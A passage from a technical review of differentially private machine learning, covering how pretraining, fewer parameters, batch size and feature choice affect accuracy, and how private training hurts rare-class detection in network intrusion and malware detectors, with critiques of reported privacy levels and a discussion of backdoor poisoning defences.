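They then looked for such concentration in a real model. They fine-tuned about seven million parameters of DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to classify film reviews at ε = 8. It reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 92% without privacy. They collected the gradients from 2,000 training steps and found the 100 strongest directions. When they repeated the private training with the gradients restricted to those 100 directions, but with noise still added to all seven million parameters, accuracy was as high as before.

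The noise in the remaining directions evidently did little harm. Li and colleagues don't treat the experiment as a full test of their condition, and the network is not convex. They also point out that models of similar size usually lose a lot of accuracy when developers train them privately from scratch. Fine-tuning probably needs fewer directions because the model has already learned most of what the task requires.

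### Public pretraining and smaller updates

Pretraining on public data can almost eliminate the accuracy lost to private training. In *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features*, Mehta, Krichene and colleagues (2022) started from image networks pretrained without privacy and trained only the last layer privately. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, that layer had about 1.7 million parameters. Accuracy reached 88.0% at ε = 8 and 84.3% at ε = 0.1, compared with 88.9% without privacy.

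Some of this success came from the training method. In ordinary DP-SGD, each image affects the gradients for all 1,000 classes. The team found that a form of least-squares regression could use one noisy summary of the image features for all the classes, which greatly reduced the noise needed at low ε.

Mehta and colleagues report that the accuracy gap between private and ordinary training typically widens as models grow, but that larger pretrained models gave better results under private training. Both findings can hold because a larger pretrained network supplies better features, while private training still updates only the last layer.

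Low-rank fine-tuning also reduces the number of trained parameters. It keeps a large weight matrix fixed and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a correction of rank 8, this gives 16,000 trained parameters instead of a million, and a noise vector about an eighth as long. The gain in accuracy is probably smaller than this suggests. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that private fine-tuning of all parameters can do almost as well as fine-tuning a few, which makes sense if most of the removed noise was harmless.

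Training fewer parameters can raise accuracy even without public data, but only when privacy is strong. Bao and colleagues took a network with 1.36 million parameters, left its first layers at their random starting values and trained the remaining 33,482 parameters on MNIST. This raised accuracy from 51.3% to 73.1% at ε = 0.34 but lowered it from 90.1% to 84.3% at ε = 2.11. Wei and colleagues found the same trade-off for methods that compress the parameters of large models.

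Public pretraining also carries a privacy risk. The paper *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. A model may already have memorised personal information from its pretraining text, and anyone who downloads the model can try to extract it.

### Very large batches

Google avoided that problem with VaultGemma by training all one billion parameters privately from the start. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (word pieces). The noise multiplier was 0.614 and the expected batch size was 517,989 sequences, so the length of the noise on the averaged gradient was about 4% of the clipping norm. With the same noise multiplier and batches of 1,000, it would have been 19 times the norm.

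Batches of this size take a lot of computation. Over the course of 100,000 steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of its dataset, on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. The VaultGemma team also shortened the training sequences so that it could use larger batches. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for predicting the loss of private language models. The team chose its settings with a version of this method that uses the model size, the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. The loss it predicted for the final model was within 1% of the actual loss.

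The result was still far less capable than an ordinary model of the same size:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The VaultGemma team judged its model comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap to Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older training recipe rather than from privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) later measured how much of each model's writing was factually correct. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, Gemma 3 scored 51.9% and GPT-2 scored 27.7%. On science topics, VaultGemma scored about the same as GPT-2 (39.5% and 39.1%), while Gemma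 3 scored 50.4%.

*How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) reports that the best batch size was 32 to 64 in ordinary training and 1,024 to 4,096 in private training, with the amount of training data held fixed. The ranking of optimisers also changed with batch size, so a comparison at one size can be misleading. However, *Lap2* (2026) found that accuracy slowly fell as batches grew beyond some point.

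Both results fit the calculation for a whole run. With very small batches, the formula gives a noise multiplier σ well below 1, where the actual privacy loss grows much faster than the formula predicts, so increasing the batch size helps. Once σ is about 1 or more, larger batches mainly result in fewer steps with less noise in each.

*Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) gives rules for transferring training settings from narrow networks to wide ones, but none for deeper networks, because noise accumulates from layer to layer. Bao and colleagues also found that noise harmed deep networks more than wide ones with the same number of trained parameters.

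### Using fewer features

A developer who trains on tables of measurements can reduce the noise by leaving out some columns. In a linear model where a feature x has weight w and every weight receives privacy noise with standard deviation s, dropping the feature causes a squared error of w²x², while keeping it adds an expected squared error of s²x². If the model would otherwise fit perfectly, the feature is worth keeping only if its weight is larger in magnitude than s. With s = 0.3, a feature with weight 0.2 would make a private model less accurate, even though it would make an ordinary model more accurate.

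Bao and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on the Adult data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without differential privacy, the model was most accurate with all 108 features. At ε = 0.1, it was 78.6% accurate with the best five features and 70.9% accurate with all 108. About three quarters of the people in the dataset earned less than the threshold, so always predicting the lower income would have been more accurate than using the private model with all 108 features.

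Even choosing features at random could help. On a breast cancer dataset with 43 features and only 191 training records, the results were as follows:

| ε | All features | Random features | Features chosen for private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 54.2% | 55.1% |
| 5 | 56.7% | 59.3% | 64.2% |
| 10 | 61.8% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| 40 | 72.1% | 70.6% | 73.6% |

These tests used objective perturbation. A repeat with DP-SGD showed less regular differences.

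Noise can also change which features are best. In an example from Shen and colleagues, two classes differ by 5 on one measurement with variance 1, and by 10 on another with variance 10. The first separates the classes better, but if privacy noise adds 9 to both variances, the second does. Features tuned for an ordinary detector may therefore work poorly in a private one.

### Choosing features privately

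Choosing features by looking at private data uses privacy budget, because the choice can reveal something about the records. The ε of 0.1 in the Adult experiment covers training the model but not choosing its five features.

Of the feature-selection methods that Bao and colleagues tried on the breast cancer data, the most accurate trained about 2,300 private models on different sets of features and kept the best. Each model had an ε of 0.1, but the whole search had an ε of about 50. Another method had an ε of only 2.31, not counting the final model. It measured how strongly the features were related to the label and to one another, added noise once to those measurements, and could then compare any number of feature sets without further loss of privacy.

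Searching for a network design similarly weakened the privacy guarantee. On MNIST, where training one model had an ε of 2.11, a search guided by earlier results brought the total to 22.3. A random search that revealed only the best design had a total of 3.51, but took about 350 hours of processor time, compared with at most 15 for the guided search. Developers can avoid this additional privacy loss entirely by using public data or expert knowledge to choose features and settings.

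### Why rare classes lose most

Large datasets and public pretraining help least with classes that have few records. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov first reported in 2019 that private training widens the accuracy gap between common and rare groups. In ordinary training, the large gradients from a rare class partly offset its small number of records, but clipping shrinks those gradients.

Suppose that, late in training, a batch contains 990 common records and 10 rare ones, and the clipping norm is 1. Assume for simplicity that all gradients within a class point the same way.

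| | Common class | Rare class |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each gradient | 0.05 | 5 |
| Length of the sum before clipping | 49.5 | 50 |
| Length of the sum after clipping | 49.5 | 10 |

The two classes had almost equal influence before clipping, and afterwards the common class has five times as much. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *INO-SGD*, give a condition from earlier work for whether a small enough training step improves the model on the rare class:

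1 + cos(angle between the two sums) · (common sum / rare sum) > 0

If the cosine is −0.5, the left-hand side is about 0.5 before clipping and −1.5 after it, so clipping turns a step that would have improved the rare class into one that makes it worse. At σ = 1, the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 1, which is a tenth of the rare class's clipped sum and a fiftieth of the common class's.

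Models trained without differential privacy often do badly on rare classes at first and catch up later, once they fit the common classes and the gradients from those classes shrink. Tian and colleagues point out that private training may use up its privacy budget before the rare classes catch up. The usual remedies for unbalanced data also work less well in private training. Giving rare records more weight in the loss lengthens their gradients, but clipping shortens them again. Drawing rare records more often weakens their privacy, and discarding common records wastes data.

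*INO-SGD* reduces the weight of less important gradients within each batch, so that harder records have more influence. Tian and colleagues designed it for a related problem, in which some data owners demand stronger privacy than others and the model then performs worse on their data. They attribute the 2019 effect to a different cause, so their results don't establish that the method would improve accuracy on rare classes under ordinary DP-SGD.

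No correction can remove the loss entirely, because the bound that stops a few planted records from changing a model also limits what it can learn from a few genuine ones. Suppose that, with no samples of a new malware family in its training data, a detector recognises the family in 1% of training runs. With five samples, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the Gaussian bound caps this at about 16%. With 20 samples, the bound no longer prevents reliable detection, though clipping and noise may still prevent it.

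## The cost in network intrusion detection

A network intrusion detector usually learns from flow records. A flow is one exchange between two machines, and its record summarises it in a few dozen numbers, such as its duration, the packets and bytes sent each way, and the time between packets. Each training record also has a label, either "normal" or a type of attack.

Some types of attack are far more common than others. RT-IoT 2022, a public dataset of traffic from connected devices, has 123,117 records with 79 features each. One kind of flood attack makes up 94,659 records (77%), while the rarest attack, a type of port scan, makes up only 28. Rare attacks can still be the most serious, since an intruder with a stolen password may need only a few connections.

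Flow records omit message content but show which devices were active, when, and which services they used. Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, note that European data protection law may treat such records as personal data, so organisations cannot easily pool them. Yet each organisation sees only some of the attacks. Federated learning is a natural compromise, but it lets a hostile member mislabel its records or send false updates. An outsider can also poison a detector by sending it malicious traffic while it is learning what is normal.

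### Ten clients and nine kinds of attack

Tory and colleagues tested differentially private federated training against two kinds of malicious client. They randomly divided 175,341 records from UNSW-NB15, a benchmark with nine attack categories, among ten clients. Each client trained with DP-SGD, and the server took the median of the clients' values for each parameter. In the attacks, 20% or 40% of the clients either inverted their labels or sent random numbers as updates.

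Poor tuning caused more than three quarters of the F1 loss first measured at ε = 1. The team initially used a learning rate of 0.05 at every privacy level, and F1 fell from 0.954 without differential privacy to 0.007 at ε = 1. The learning rate multiplies the noise as well as the gradient, so a rate that suits clean gradients can let the noise move the model far from a good solution. With the rate adjusted for ε, F1 rose to 0.738 at ε = 1 and was 0.85 at ε = 3. The remaining drop of 0.216 at ε = 1 is still large, although better settings might reduce it further.

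Detection was worst for rare attacks. After tuning, the detector at ε = 1 found 42 of 80 Shellcode records (52.5%) and one of five Worms records (20%). Shellcode attacks inject a small program into a victim's machine, and worms spread by themselves. The 95% confidence interval is about 41% to 64% for Shellcode but 0.5% to 72% for Worms, so the Worms figure is almost uninformative. At ε = 3, the detector found four or all five of the Worms records.

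The paper describes the five Worms records as the total across all ten clients, but its percentages for the attack categories imply a pool of about 17,500 records, a tenth of the dataset. The five are therefore more likely to be test records.

Tory and colleagues suggest that noise makes honest updates about rare attacks look like hostile ones, and that the median then suppresses them. This explanation fits the earlier finding that noise interferes with robust aggregation, but the experiment can't confirm it because every private run used the median. A private run with plain averaging would have shown whether the median did any extra damage.

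The data were divided at random, so all ten clients had the same mix of attacks. This probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. If only one of ten companies had ever seen a worm, taking the median could discard that company's contribution even without noise.

### A fairness ratio that rises under attack

Tory and colleagues measured how evenly the detector covered the nine categories by dividing the lowest detection rate by the highest. They count a ratio of at least 0.8 as fair. The table gives the ratios for their standard network.

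| Privacy | No attack | 20% of clients invert labels | 40% invert labels | 40% send random updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 0.750 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.774 |
| ε = 3 | 0.473 | 0.498 | 0.581 | 0.509 |
| ε = 1 | 0.205 | 0.393 | 0.408 | 0.205 |

Inverting labels raised the ratio at every privacy level and doubled it at ε = 1. The inverted labels are unlikely to have improved the detector that much. The ratio can also rise because the detector gets worse at finding the best-covered category of attack. For example, a detector that finds only 10% of every kind of attack has a perfect ratio of 1.

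The ratio at ε = 1 also depends on a few records. Without an attack, detecting one Worm in five gives a ratio of 0.205 if the best category has a detection rate of 98%. A ratio of 0.408 could mean that the detector found one more Worm, or that it still found only one while the rate for its best category fell to 49%. The paper reports that the detection rate for Worms stayed at 20% in every scenario, which points to the second explanation.

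The reported privacy level is doubtful. Tory and colleagues report noise of σ = 0.189 at ε = 1. If σ is the usual noise multiplier, a single training step with ordinary batch sizes would already have an ε far above 1. The paper doesn't state δ or the privacy unit, so readers can't recalculate the guarantee. If the real ε is much larger, a detector trained at a true ε of 1 would probably lose more accuracy than this one did.

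### Traffic from two homes

Lipcsey-Magyar and Pekar (2026), in *Feature Suppression and Differential Privacy for Residential Traffic Classification*, give the clearest account of which classes differential privacy harms most. They recorded 1.62 million flows on the routers of two homes and trained a shared model to sort them into six categories. The categories are ordinary network uses rather than attacks, but the records have the same form as intrusion detection data and a similar class imbalance.

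The private model had ε = 8, with one flow as the privacy unit. They compared it with an ordinary model and with one that left out four of the 16 features, those describing the gaps between packets. The table gives F1 scores for the smaller home, averaged over five runs:

| Category | Flows | All features | Without timing features | DP-SGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 336,632 | 0.937 | 0.946 | 0.935 |
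| Network | 254,471 | 0.975 | 0.977 | 0.963 |
| Collaborative | 14,054 | 0.132 | 0.153 | 0.074 |
| Social network | 6,719 | 0.247 | 0.233 | 0.007 |
| System | 4,417 | 0.666 | 0.725 | 0.332 |
| Media | 2,991 | 0.163 | 0.108 | 0.021 |

DP-SGD hardly affected the two categories that make up 95% of this home's traffic. But it halved the score for system traffic and left the model almost unable to recognise social networks and media. Some of these scores were already poor without DP-SGD.

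Rarity doesn't fully explain the changes in score. In the larger home, the score for collaborative tools fell from 0.333 to 0.098 even though that home had 21,258 such flows, while the score for media rose from 0.466 to 0.626.

Dropping the timing features preserved performance much better than DP-SGD did. Macro F1, which averages the scores of all classes with equal weight, was 0.596 with all features, 0.619 without timing and 0.503 with DP-SGD. The model without timing scored higher than the private one in all five runs. A larger network with 10,822 parameters widened the gap, raising the scores to 0.746 without timing and 0.555 with DP-SGD. DP-SGD also took about 3.4 times as long to train.

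Leaving out features gives no privacy guarantee, however, because it doesn't limit how much one flow can change the model. The model can still memorise the 12 remaining features, and these may reveal the missing ones. The average gap between packets, for example, is roughly the flow's duration divided by its number of packets, and both are among the 12.

Lipcsey-Magyar and Pekar also ran two membership inference attacks on the finished models. Both did little better than chance, whether or not the model was trained with DP-SGD. This is mildly reassuring about the model trained without it, but stronger attacks might succeed, and these two did not examine the updates that a server would see during training.

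The comparison probably overstates how much differential privacy reduces performance. The private model used the same learning rate and batch size as the others, and Lipcsey-Magyar and Pekar stress that they did not tune it. Given the UNSW-NB15 result, an untuned private model is weak evidence of how much of that loss is unavoidable.

The guarantee at ε = 8 covers only single flows. The larger home produced about 84,000 recorded flows per day, so protecting one flow does almost nothing to hide a household's habits. Lipcsey-Magyar and Pekar also adapted a method that protects a home's entire dataset at the same ε. Its macro F1 was only 0.416, though its models were trained and tested differently.

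### How accuracy hides a lost attack

Most papers on intrusion detection report overall accuracy first, but it falls very little when a detector stops recognising a rare class. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 flows in a test set belong to a rare attack. The detector below, trained with differential privacy, handles the common classes as well as one trained without it but misses every flow from the rare attack.

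| | Flows | Ordinary detector, correct | Private detector, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 90,000 | 89,550 | 89,550 |
| Floods | 9,900 | 9,801 | 9,801 |
| Rare attack | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | | 99.43% | 99.35% |
| Average detection rate of the three classes | | 92.8% | 66.2% |

Accuracy falls by 0.08 percentage points. If the private detector also raised 100 fewer false alarms on normal traffic, its accuracy would be higher than the ordinary detector's. The class average shows the loss here, but would show it less clearly with more classes. With 20, no longer detecting this attack would lower the average by only four points.

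*PrivFly* (Menssouri and Amhoud, 2026) reports a real case of this in traffic to and from a small drone. The rarest of three attacks used stolen credentials to send the drone commands and made up 0.05% of the traffic. An ordinary neural network detected it well. With DP-SGD at ε = 11.17, accuracy was still 97%, but the network detected none of the four test examples of this attack. Macro F1 was 73%, roughly the average if three classes scored 97% and the fourth scored zero.

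Weakening privacy to ε = 219 raised macro F1 by only one point. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss function made no difference, as expected under clipping. The drop in detection must have come from the way this model was trained, because a guarantee of ε = 11 is easily loose enough for a model to learn an attack from ten training examples.

The neural network trained without DP may also have been less good than it looked. Menssouri and Amhoud found that it recognised the rare attack partly by a fixed network address, which would not work on another computer network. Part of what DP removed was therefore probably reliance on that address.

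### Synthetic records and their privacy cost

Menssouri and Amhoud restored detection by expanding the ten training examples to 500 before private training. They used SMOTE, which creates synthetic records by interpolating between a real record and one of its neighbours. Together with a separately trained encoder, this raised macro F1 to 99% at the same stated ε.

That ε no longer describes how well the real records are protected. DP-SGD limits the influence of each row in the training set, but each real example now helps shape many rows. If 490 synthetic records each draw on two of the ten originals, an original affects 98 of them on average, as well as its own row. By group privacy, the formal guarantee for those ten records becomes practically worthless. Menssouri and Amhoud also describe adding noise only when training the classifier, so the encoder may leak information too.

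Other private detectors also use SMOTE. *FedSMOTE-DP*, a detector for medical devices published in March 2026, applies it at each client and reports 94.60% accuracy at ε = 3. Oversampling can make a private detector more useful, but its designers have to count every copy when calculating the privacy loss.

### Larger tests on connected devices

*FedMamba-IoMT* (Al-Sharo, Tawfik and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the smallest losses. Its detector has about 135,000 parameters and was trained across ten simulated clients on three datasets of traffic from connected devices.

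| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy, no DP | Accuracy, ε = 1 | Macro F1, no DP | Macro F1, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | 15 | 99.5% | 96.8% | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| CICIoMT2024 | 19 | 99.5% | 96.2% | 97.9% | 92.8% |
| Gotham 2025 | 8 | 98.9% | 95.3% | 95.4% | 91.5% |

Macro F1 fell more than accuracy on all three datasets, so detection of rare attacks probably worsened most, but the paper gives no scores for individual classes under DP. On CICIoMT2024, macro F1 fell by about five points, which could mean a modest loss in every class or a complete failure to detect one of the 19 classes.

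The stated ε values are probably too low, meaning that training was less private than reported. Al-Sharo and colleagues trained for up to 50 rounds of five epochs (passes over the data) and counted each epoch as one gradient step, for a total of 250. With batches of 1,024, an average client in the Edge-IIoTset experiment would need about 170 steps per epoch. For the run with a stated ε of 3, the Gaussian approximation gives an ε of about 7 if training lasted all 50 rounds and each client took part in 60% of them. The reported accuracy may still be a fair guide to what to expect at that weaker level of privacy.

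*Quantum-aware secure blockchain intrusion detection system for industrial IoT networks*, published in December 2025, reports a steeper decline in accuracy as noise increases. It fell by less than 1% at a stated ε of 3.84, by about 4.7% at 0.96 and by more than 9% at 0.53. These ε values also look too small for the noise. If the paper's σ of 0.1 is in units of the clipping norm, one round without random sampling would have an ε of about 90, and the system trained for 50 rounds.

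Islam, Abdullah and Saha (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Hierarchical Fog Federated Learning (PP-HFFL) for IoT Intrusion Detection*, report almost no loss of performance from DP. On CIC-IoT 2023, with ten clients, accuracy was 98.77% without DP and 98.72% at ε = 5. But the F1 score without DP was only 65.37%, so the detector was already poor at detecting some attacks. They give only accuracy for the private models and say that the other measures followed a similar pattern.

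Even the accuracy figures are questionable. In 8 of the 20 configurations tested at ε = 5, accuracy with DP matches accuracy without it to two decimal places, which is surprising for a procedure that adds random noise. Islam and colleagues also list a noise multiplier of 1.0 while varying ε from 1 to 10, but the same noise would give the same ε if the data, batch size and number of steps were unchanged.

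### What published results leave out

Of these recent studies, only Lipcsey-Magyar and Pekar give ε, the privacy unit and a score for every class. Menssouri and Amhoud show which class their model lost but do not state δ or the privacy unit.

Reporting is often incomplete in the wider field too. Al-Sharo and colleagues list 18 earlier results on two of their datasets, most from detectors without DP, and nine have no F1 score. One detector in the list that used DP had 97.31% accuracy and an F1 score of 92.69%.

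Results for private detectors that include both ε and per-class scores are especially hard to find for two older benchmarks, CIC-IDS2017 and NSL-KDD. Al-Sharo and colleagues cite a private detector with 99.31% accuracy on NSL-KDD, but on either dataset accuracy is a poor measure of how well a detector finds rare attacks. In *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026), several detectors without DP had about 99.5% accuracy on CIC-IDS2017, yet their average detection rate for rare attacks ranged from 56% to 75%. On NSL-KDD, *Transformer-Based Multi-Source Transfer Learning for Intrusion Detection Models* reports that removing one component of a detector lowered its detection rate for attempts to gain administrator rights from 89.7% to 75.2%, while average accuracy fell by only 1.3 points.

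Scores can also be high because the task is easier. *Privacy-preserving intrusion detection in IoT smart homes* attributes most published scores near 0.98 to detectors that only separate attacks from normal traffic or distinguish a few broad types. Islam and colleagues merged 34 classes into seven, which raised the accuracy of ordinary federated training from 87.78% to 99.05%. If DP causes only a small loss on a simplified task like this, it may still cause a larger one on the original task.

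### When noise improved detection

Noise can also help a detector that looks for anything unusual instead of learning each attack from examples. In *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, Du, Jia and Song (2019) argue that an ordinary model may memorise the odd records in its training data and later treat similar ones as normal. A private model predicts those records poorly, so they stand out. The same poor fit to unusual records harms a classifier on rare attacks.

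The idea was tested on DeepLog, a neural network that reads system logs and predicts the next entry. It raises an alarm if the actual entry is not among its k most likely predictions. The logs came from 203 machines running Hadoop, software for processing large datasets. Training used 4,855 normal sessions, and the test set contained 553,366 normal and 16,838 abnormal ones. The private version used the same network with a clipping norm of 1 and various amounts of noise.

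| Detector | Missed anomalies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLog, best published result | 619 | 833 |
| With DP-SGD, σ = 1, k = 18 | 383 | 762 |
| With DP-SGD, σ = 0.25, k = 15 | 123 | 1,040 |

With σ = 1, the private detector missed fewer anomalies and raised fewer false alarms. With σ = 0.25, it missed far fewer anomalies but raised more false alarms. Du and colleagues consider this a worthwhile trade-off because an administrator can check a false alarm, while a missed intrusion may go unnoticed until it does serious harm.

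Du and colleagues report that F1 improved from 93.81% to 96.29%, but the lower figure comes from their own run of DeepLog. The published DeepLog counts in the table give an F1 of about 95.7%, and both private versions reach about 96.6%, so the gain over the earlier system is closer to one percentage point. The team also used the test results to pick the best combinations of σ and k, which a company without labelled anomalies could not do.

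The training set held only normal sessions, so memorised anomalies are not the obvious explanation for this result either. At most, the ordinary network could have memorised unusual but harmless behaviour. The noise may have helped by making the network rely on the most common sequences of log entries.

Du and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in a second experiment. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on handwritten digits mixed with images of letters. They then tested whether new letters could be detected by how poorly the network reconstructed them. The scores below combine precision and detection rate across all alarm thresholds, with a maximum of 100.

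| Letters in the training data | No DP | Clipping alone | σ = 1 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 98.2 |
| 5% | 88.2 | 87.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 |
| 10% | 68.1 | 74.7 | 80.1 | 97.5 |

Clipping alone gave the full benefit when letters were rare, but when they were common it did little and noise gave most of the benefit. Du and colleagues had predicted from their theory that more outliers would need more noise, up to the point where the model stops learning. At σ = 50 the scores fell to about 90 to 92 in all three cases.

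Against a backdoor attack with a trigger in 1% of the training digits, however, clipping alone cut the attack's success rate from 97.1% to 0.35%, and noise added no clear benefit.

These 2019 experiments report σ without calculating ε, so they don't show how much privacy the detectors had. The later results on traffic classification don't contradict them, because those models had to identify each rare class, while an anomaly detector only has to flag an attack as unusual. It may also flag rare legitimate activity, though.

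## The cost in malware detection

Many malware detectors classify a program without running it, using a list of measurements. Two widely used public datasets, EMBER and Drebin, build this list in very different ways, which affects how much private training reduces accuracy.

### Programs as numbers

EMBER describes each Windows program by measurements such as how random its text strings look and how many functions it imports. The first version, which Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) used in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, has 2,351 measurements for each of 1.1 million files. A later version has 2,381 per file. Its training set holds 299,867 harmless and 299,851 malicious files, according to *Evading Malware Classifiers via Monte Carlo Mutant Feature Discovery* (2021).

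Drebin collects eight kinds of item from each Android app, including permissions, component names and web addresses in the code (Massidda, Soi and Giacinto, *Don't Trust Us*, 2026). Every distinct item in the training data gets its own column, with a 1 for apps that contain it and a 0 for the rest. The original dataset of 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps has about 545,000 columns, nearly all of them 0 for any one app.

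For a linear model, the ratio of total noise to the largest possible signal, c√d/(nε), gives a first estimate of the cost. With ε = 1 and c = 5:

| | EMBER | Drebin |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (d) | 2,382 | About 545,000 |
| Training files (n) | 599,718 | 129,013 |
| Noise relative to largest signal | 0.04% | 2.9% |

Malicious apps make up only 4.3% of Drebin, so the noise is about two thirds as long as the largest signal they could supply together, even though both ratios look small.

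That comparison overstates the harm because an app's score adds up only the weights of the items it contains. An app with 50 items picks up noise from 50 weights, not 545,000. Most of the damage falls on rare items. Over a whole training run, the noise on one weight is about as large as the contribution of five apps whose clipped gradients fall entirely on that weight. An app with 50 items spreads its gradient over all of them, so each weight gets only 0.14 (1/√50) of the clipping limit. An item therefore has to appear in about 35 apps before its weight can exceed the noise. Component names and web addresses specific to one malware family will often appear in fewer.

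Dropping rare items therefore loses little that a private model could have learned, although choosing them from private data uses up privacy budget. Hashing shortens the list without using the private data: a fixed function assigns every item to one of, say, 4,096 columns. The noise vector becomes less than a tenth as long. But noise in about 50 weights still affects an app with 50 items, and about 133 unrelated items now share each column, so hashing probably improves accuracy little.

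Hashing closes a privacy leak because the developer fixes the columns in advance. Drebin's columns come from the training data, so a column for a web address that only one app contains reveals that app's presence, no matter how much noise is added to its weight.

### Training on files from outsiders

Some vendors train their detectors partly on files that users submit. Severi and colleagues showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor by submitting harmless programs that share an unusual combination of feature values. The detector learns to treat that combination as a sign of safety, so it fails to detect malware with the same combination. The attack needs no false labels, because the submitted programs really are harmless.

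In *XRAND*, Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2023) repeated the attack. With 1% of the training files poisoned, a detector built from decision trees let through 77.8% of the malware carrying the trigger, all of which a clean detector had caught.

One percent of a 600,000-file training set is 6,000 files. That is more than the 3,367 records at which DP-SGD stopped helping the Llama model, and far more than the about 170 that a certified vote could withstand with the earlier CIFAR-10 settings. No published experiment appears to test DP-SGD against this attack, so how much it would help is unknown.

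A developer would also have to replace the decision trees, since DP-SGD works only on models trained by gradient descent. This change alone need not reduce accuracy. Severi and colleagues found that, without any attack or noise, a neural network did slightly better on EMBER than the public decision-tree model.

A defence based on clipping has had some success on Android. *Unveiling vulnerabilities in deep learning based malware detection* (2024) reports that it restored the accuracy of attacked classifiers to about 70%, and cut false positives by 45.46% under one attack and 7.67% under another. But a detector with 70% accuracy would be of little practical use.

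### Noise on explanations

Nguyen and colleagues' own defence, XRAND, applies differential privacy to a detector's explanations instead of adding noise to training. Some cloud services explain which features counted most towards each verdict. An attacker can combine many of these explanations to learn which feature values the detector associates with harmless files. XRAND randomly swaps some top-ranked features with lower-ranked ones before the service returns the explanation.

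With 1% of the files poisoned, this defence cut the attack's success against the decision trees from 77.8% to 10.2% at ε = 1. Success against a neural network fell to 5.3% at ε = 10. The explanations stayed useful, and in one example fewer than 10 of the 2,351 features changed.

The ε here describes how well XRAND hides the ranking of features. It does not protect any training file, and planted files keep their full influence on the model. XRAND makes it harder to choose a good trigger, so it would not stop an attacker who found one another way. Severi and colleagues also tested triggers chosen using a different model from the one under attack, a method that does not require the victim's explanations.

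### Detectors trained with differential privacy

Three studies report how well a malware detector performs at a stated ε. *Differentially Private Ensemble Classifiers for Data Streams* (Gondara, Wang and Carvalho, 2022) uses the EMBER dataset. *AI-powered malware detection with Differential Privacy for zero trust security* (Nawshin, Unal and colleagues, 2024) and *Differential Privacy Preservation for Graph-based Federated Learning under Malware Attacks* (Amjath and Henna, 2024) use Android apps. The privacy unit in all three is one file or one app.

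| Study | Data | Accuracy without DP | Accuracy with DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gondara and colleagues | EMBER and two other datasets | Baseline | Less than 3% lower on average at ε = 1, about 9% lower at ε = 0.2 |
| Nawshin and colleagues | 29,931 Android apps | 99.72% | 97.78% at ε = 0.1, 99.21% at ε = 1 |
| Amjath and Henna | 2,500 Android apps | 90.04% | 70.44% at ε = 5, 80% at ε = 12, 92.22% at ε = 20 |

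The EMBER study is the most informative because it deals with a problem every vendor has. Malware changes, so a detector needs regular retraining, and each retraining on the same private files adds to ε. Gondara and colleagues trained a new model on each two-week batch of files and combined the latest five models. Each file is used to train only one model, so ε stays fixed no matter how many updates follow.

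Their averages include a synthetic dataset and a house-price dataset, so the loss on EMBER alone may be larger or smaller. They also tried treating files from the first half of 2017 as public, training a network on them without noise, and retraining only its last two layers on each private batch from 2018. This gave more than 10% better results on EMBER than training the whole network privately, but the public data made no difference without DP.

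The size of the network explains much of this. It has about 8.6 million parameters, 276,000 of them in the last two layers, and each batch supplied only about 23,000 training files. By the formula above, the noise at ε = 1 is about 0.6 of the largest possible signal for the whole network and 0.1 for the last two layers.

Larger datasets could make the cost much smaller. *Toward Robust Malware Detection* (Huynh et al., 2026) lists SOREL-20M, a dataset of 20 million files. With that many files, the ratio for the whole network would fall below 0.1%. No published result appears to show how a private detector performs at that scale.

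There are several reasons to doubt the excellent Android results that Nawshin and colleagues report. They cut the data to 19 features, which they chose using the private apps without counting the resulting privacy loss. Their published algorithm clips each app's features instead of its gradient, which does not limit the gradient in a network with hidden layers. It also uses the stated ε at each of 30 steps, so even with correct clipping, a stated ε of 1 would total about 5 at δ = 0.00001.

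The task may also have been unusually easy. Eight of the 15 most useful features are component names from a single software package, which suggests that many of the apps were near-copies of one another. Nawshin and colleagues shuffled the data before splitting it, so copies of the same app could appear in both training and test sets.

Other networks lost far more accuracy on the same data. One fell from 94.77% to 78.65% at ε = 0.1. Sorting malware into types by its behaviour was also harder than detecting it, and even the team's own network fell from 94.24% to 79.5% on that task.

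Amjath and Henna represented each app as a graph of its function calls. They kept the noise multiplier at 0.5 and stopped training when ε reached its limit, so the low accuracy at ε = 5 partly reflects shorter training. Four fifths of their apps were malicious. If the task was only to separate malicious from harmless apps, labelling every app malicious would have given about 80% accuracy, the same as the private model at ε = 12.

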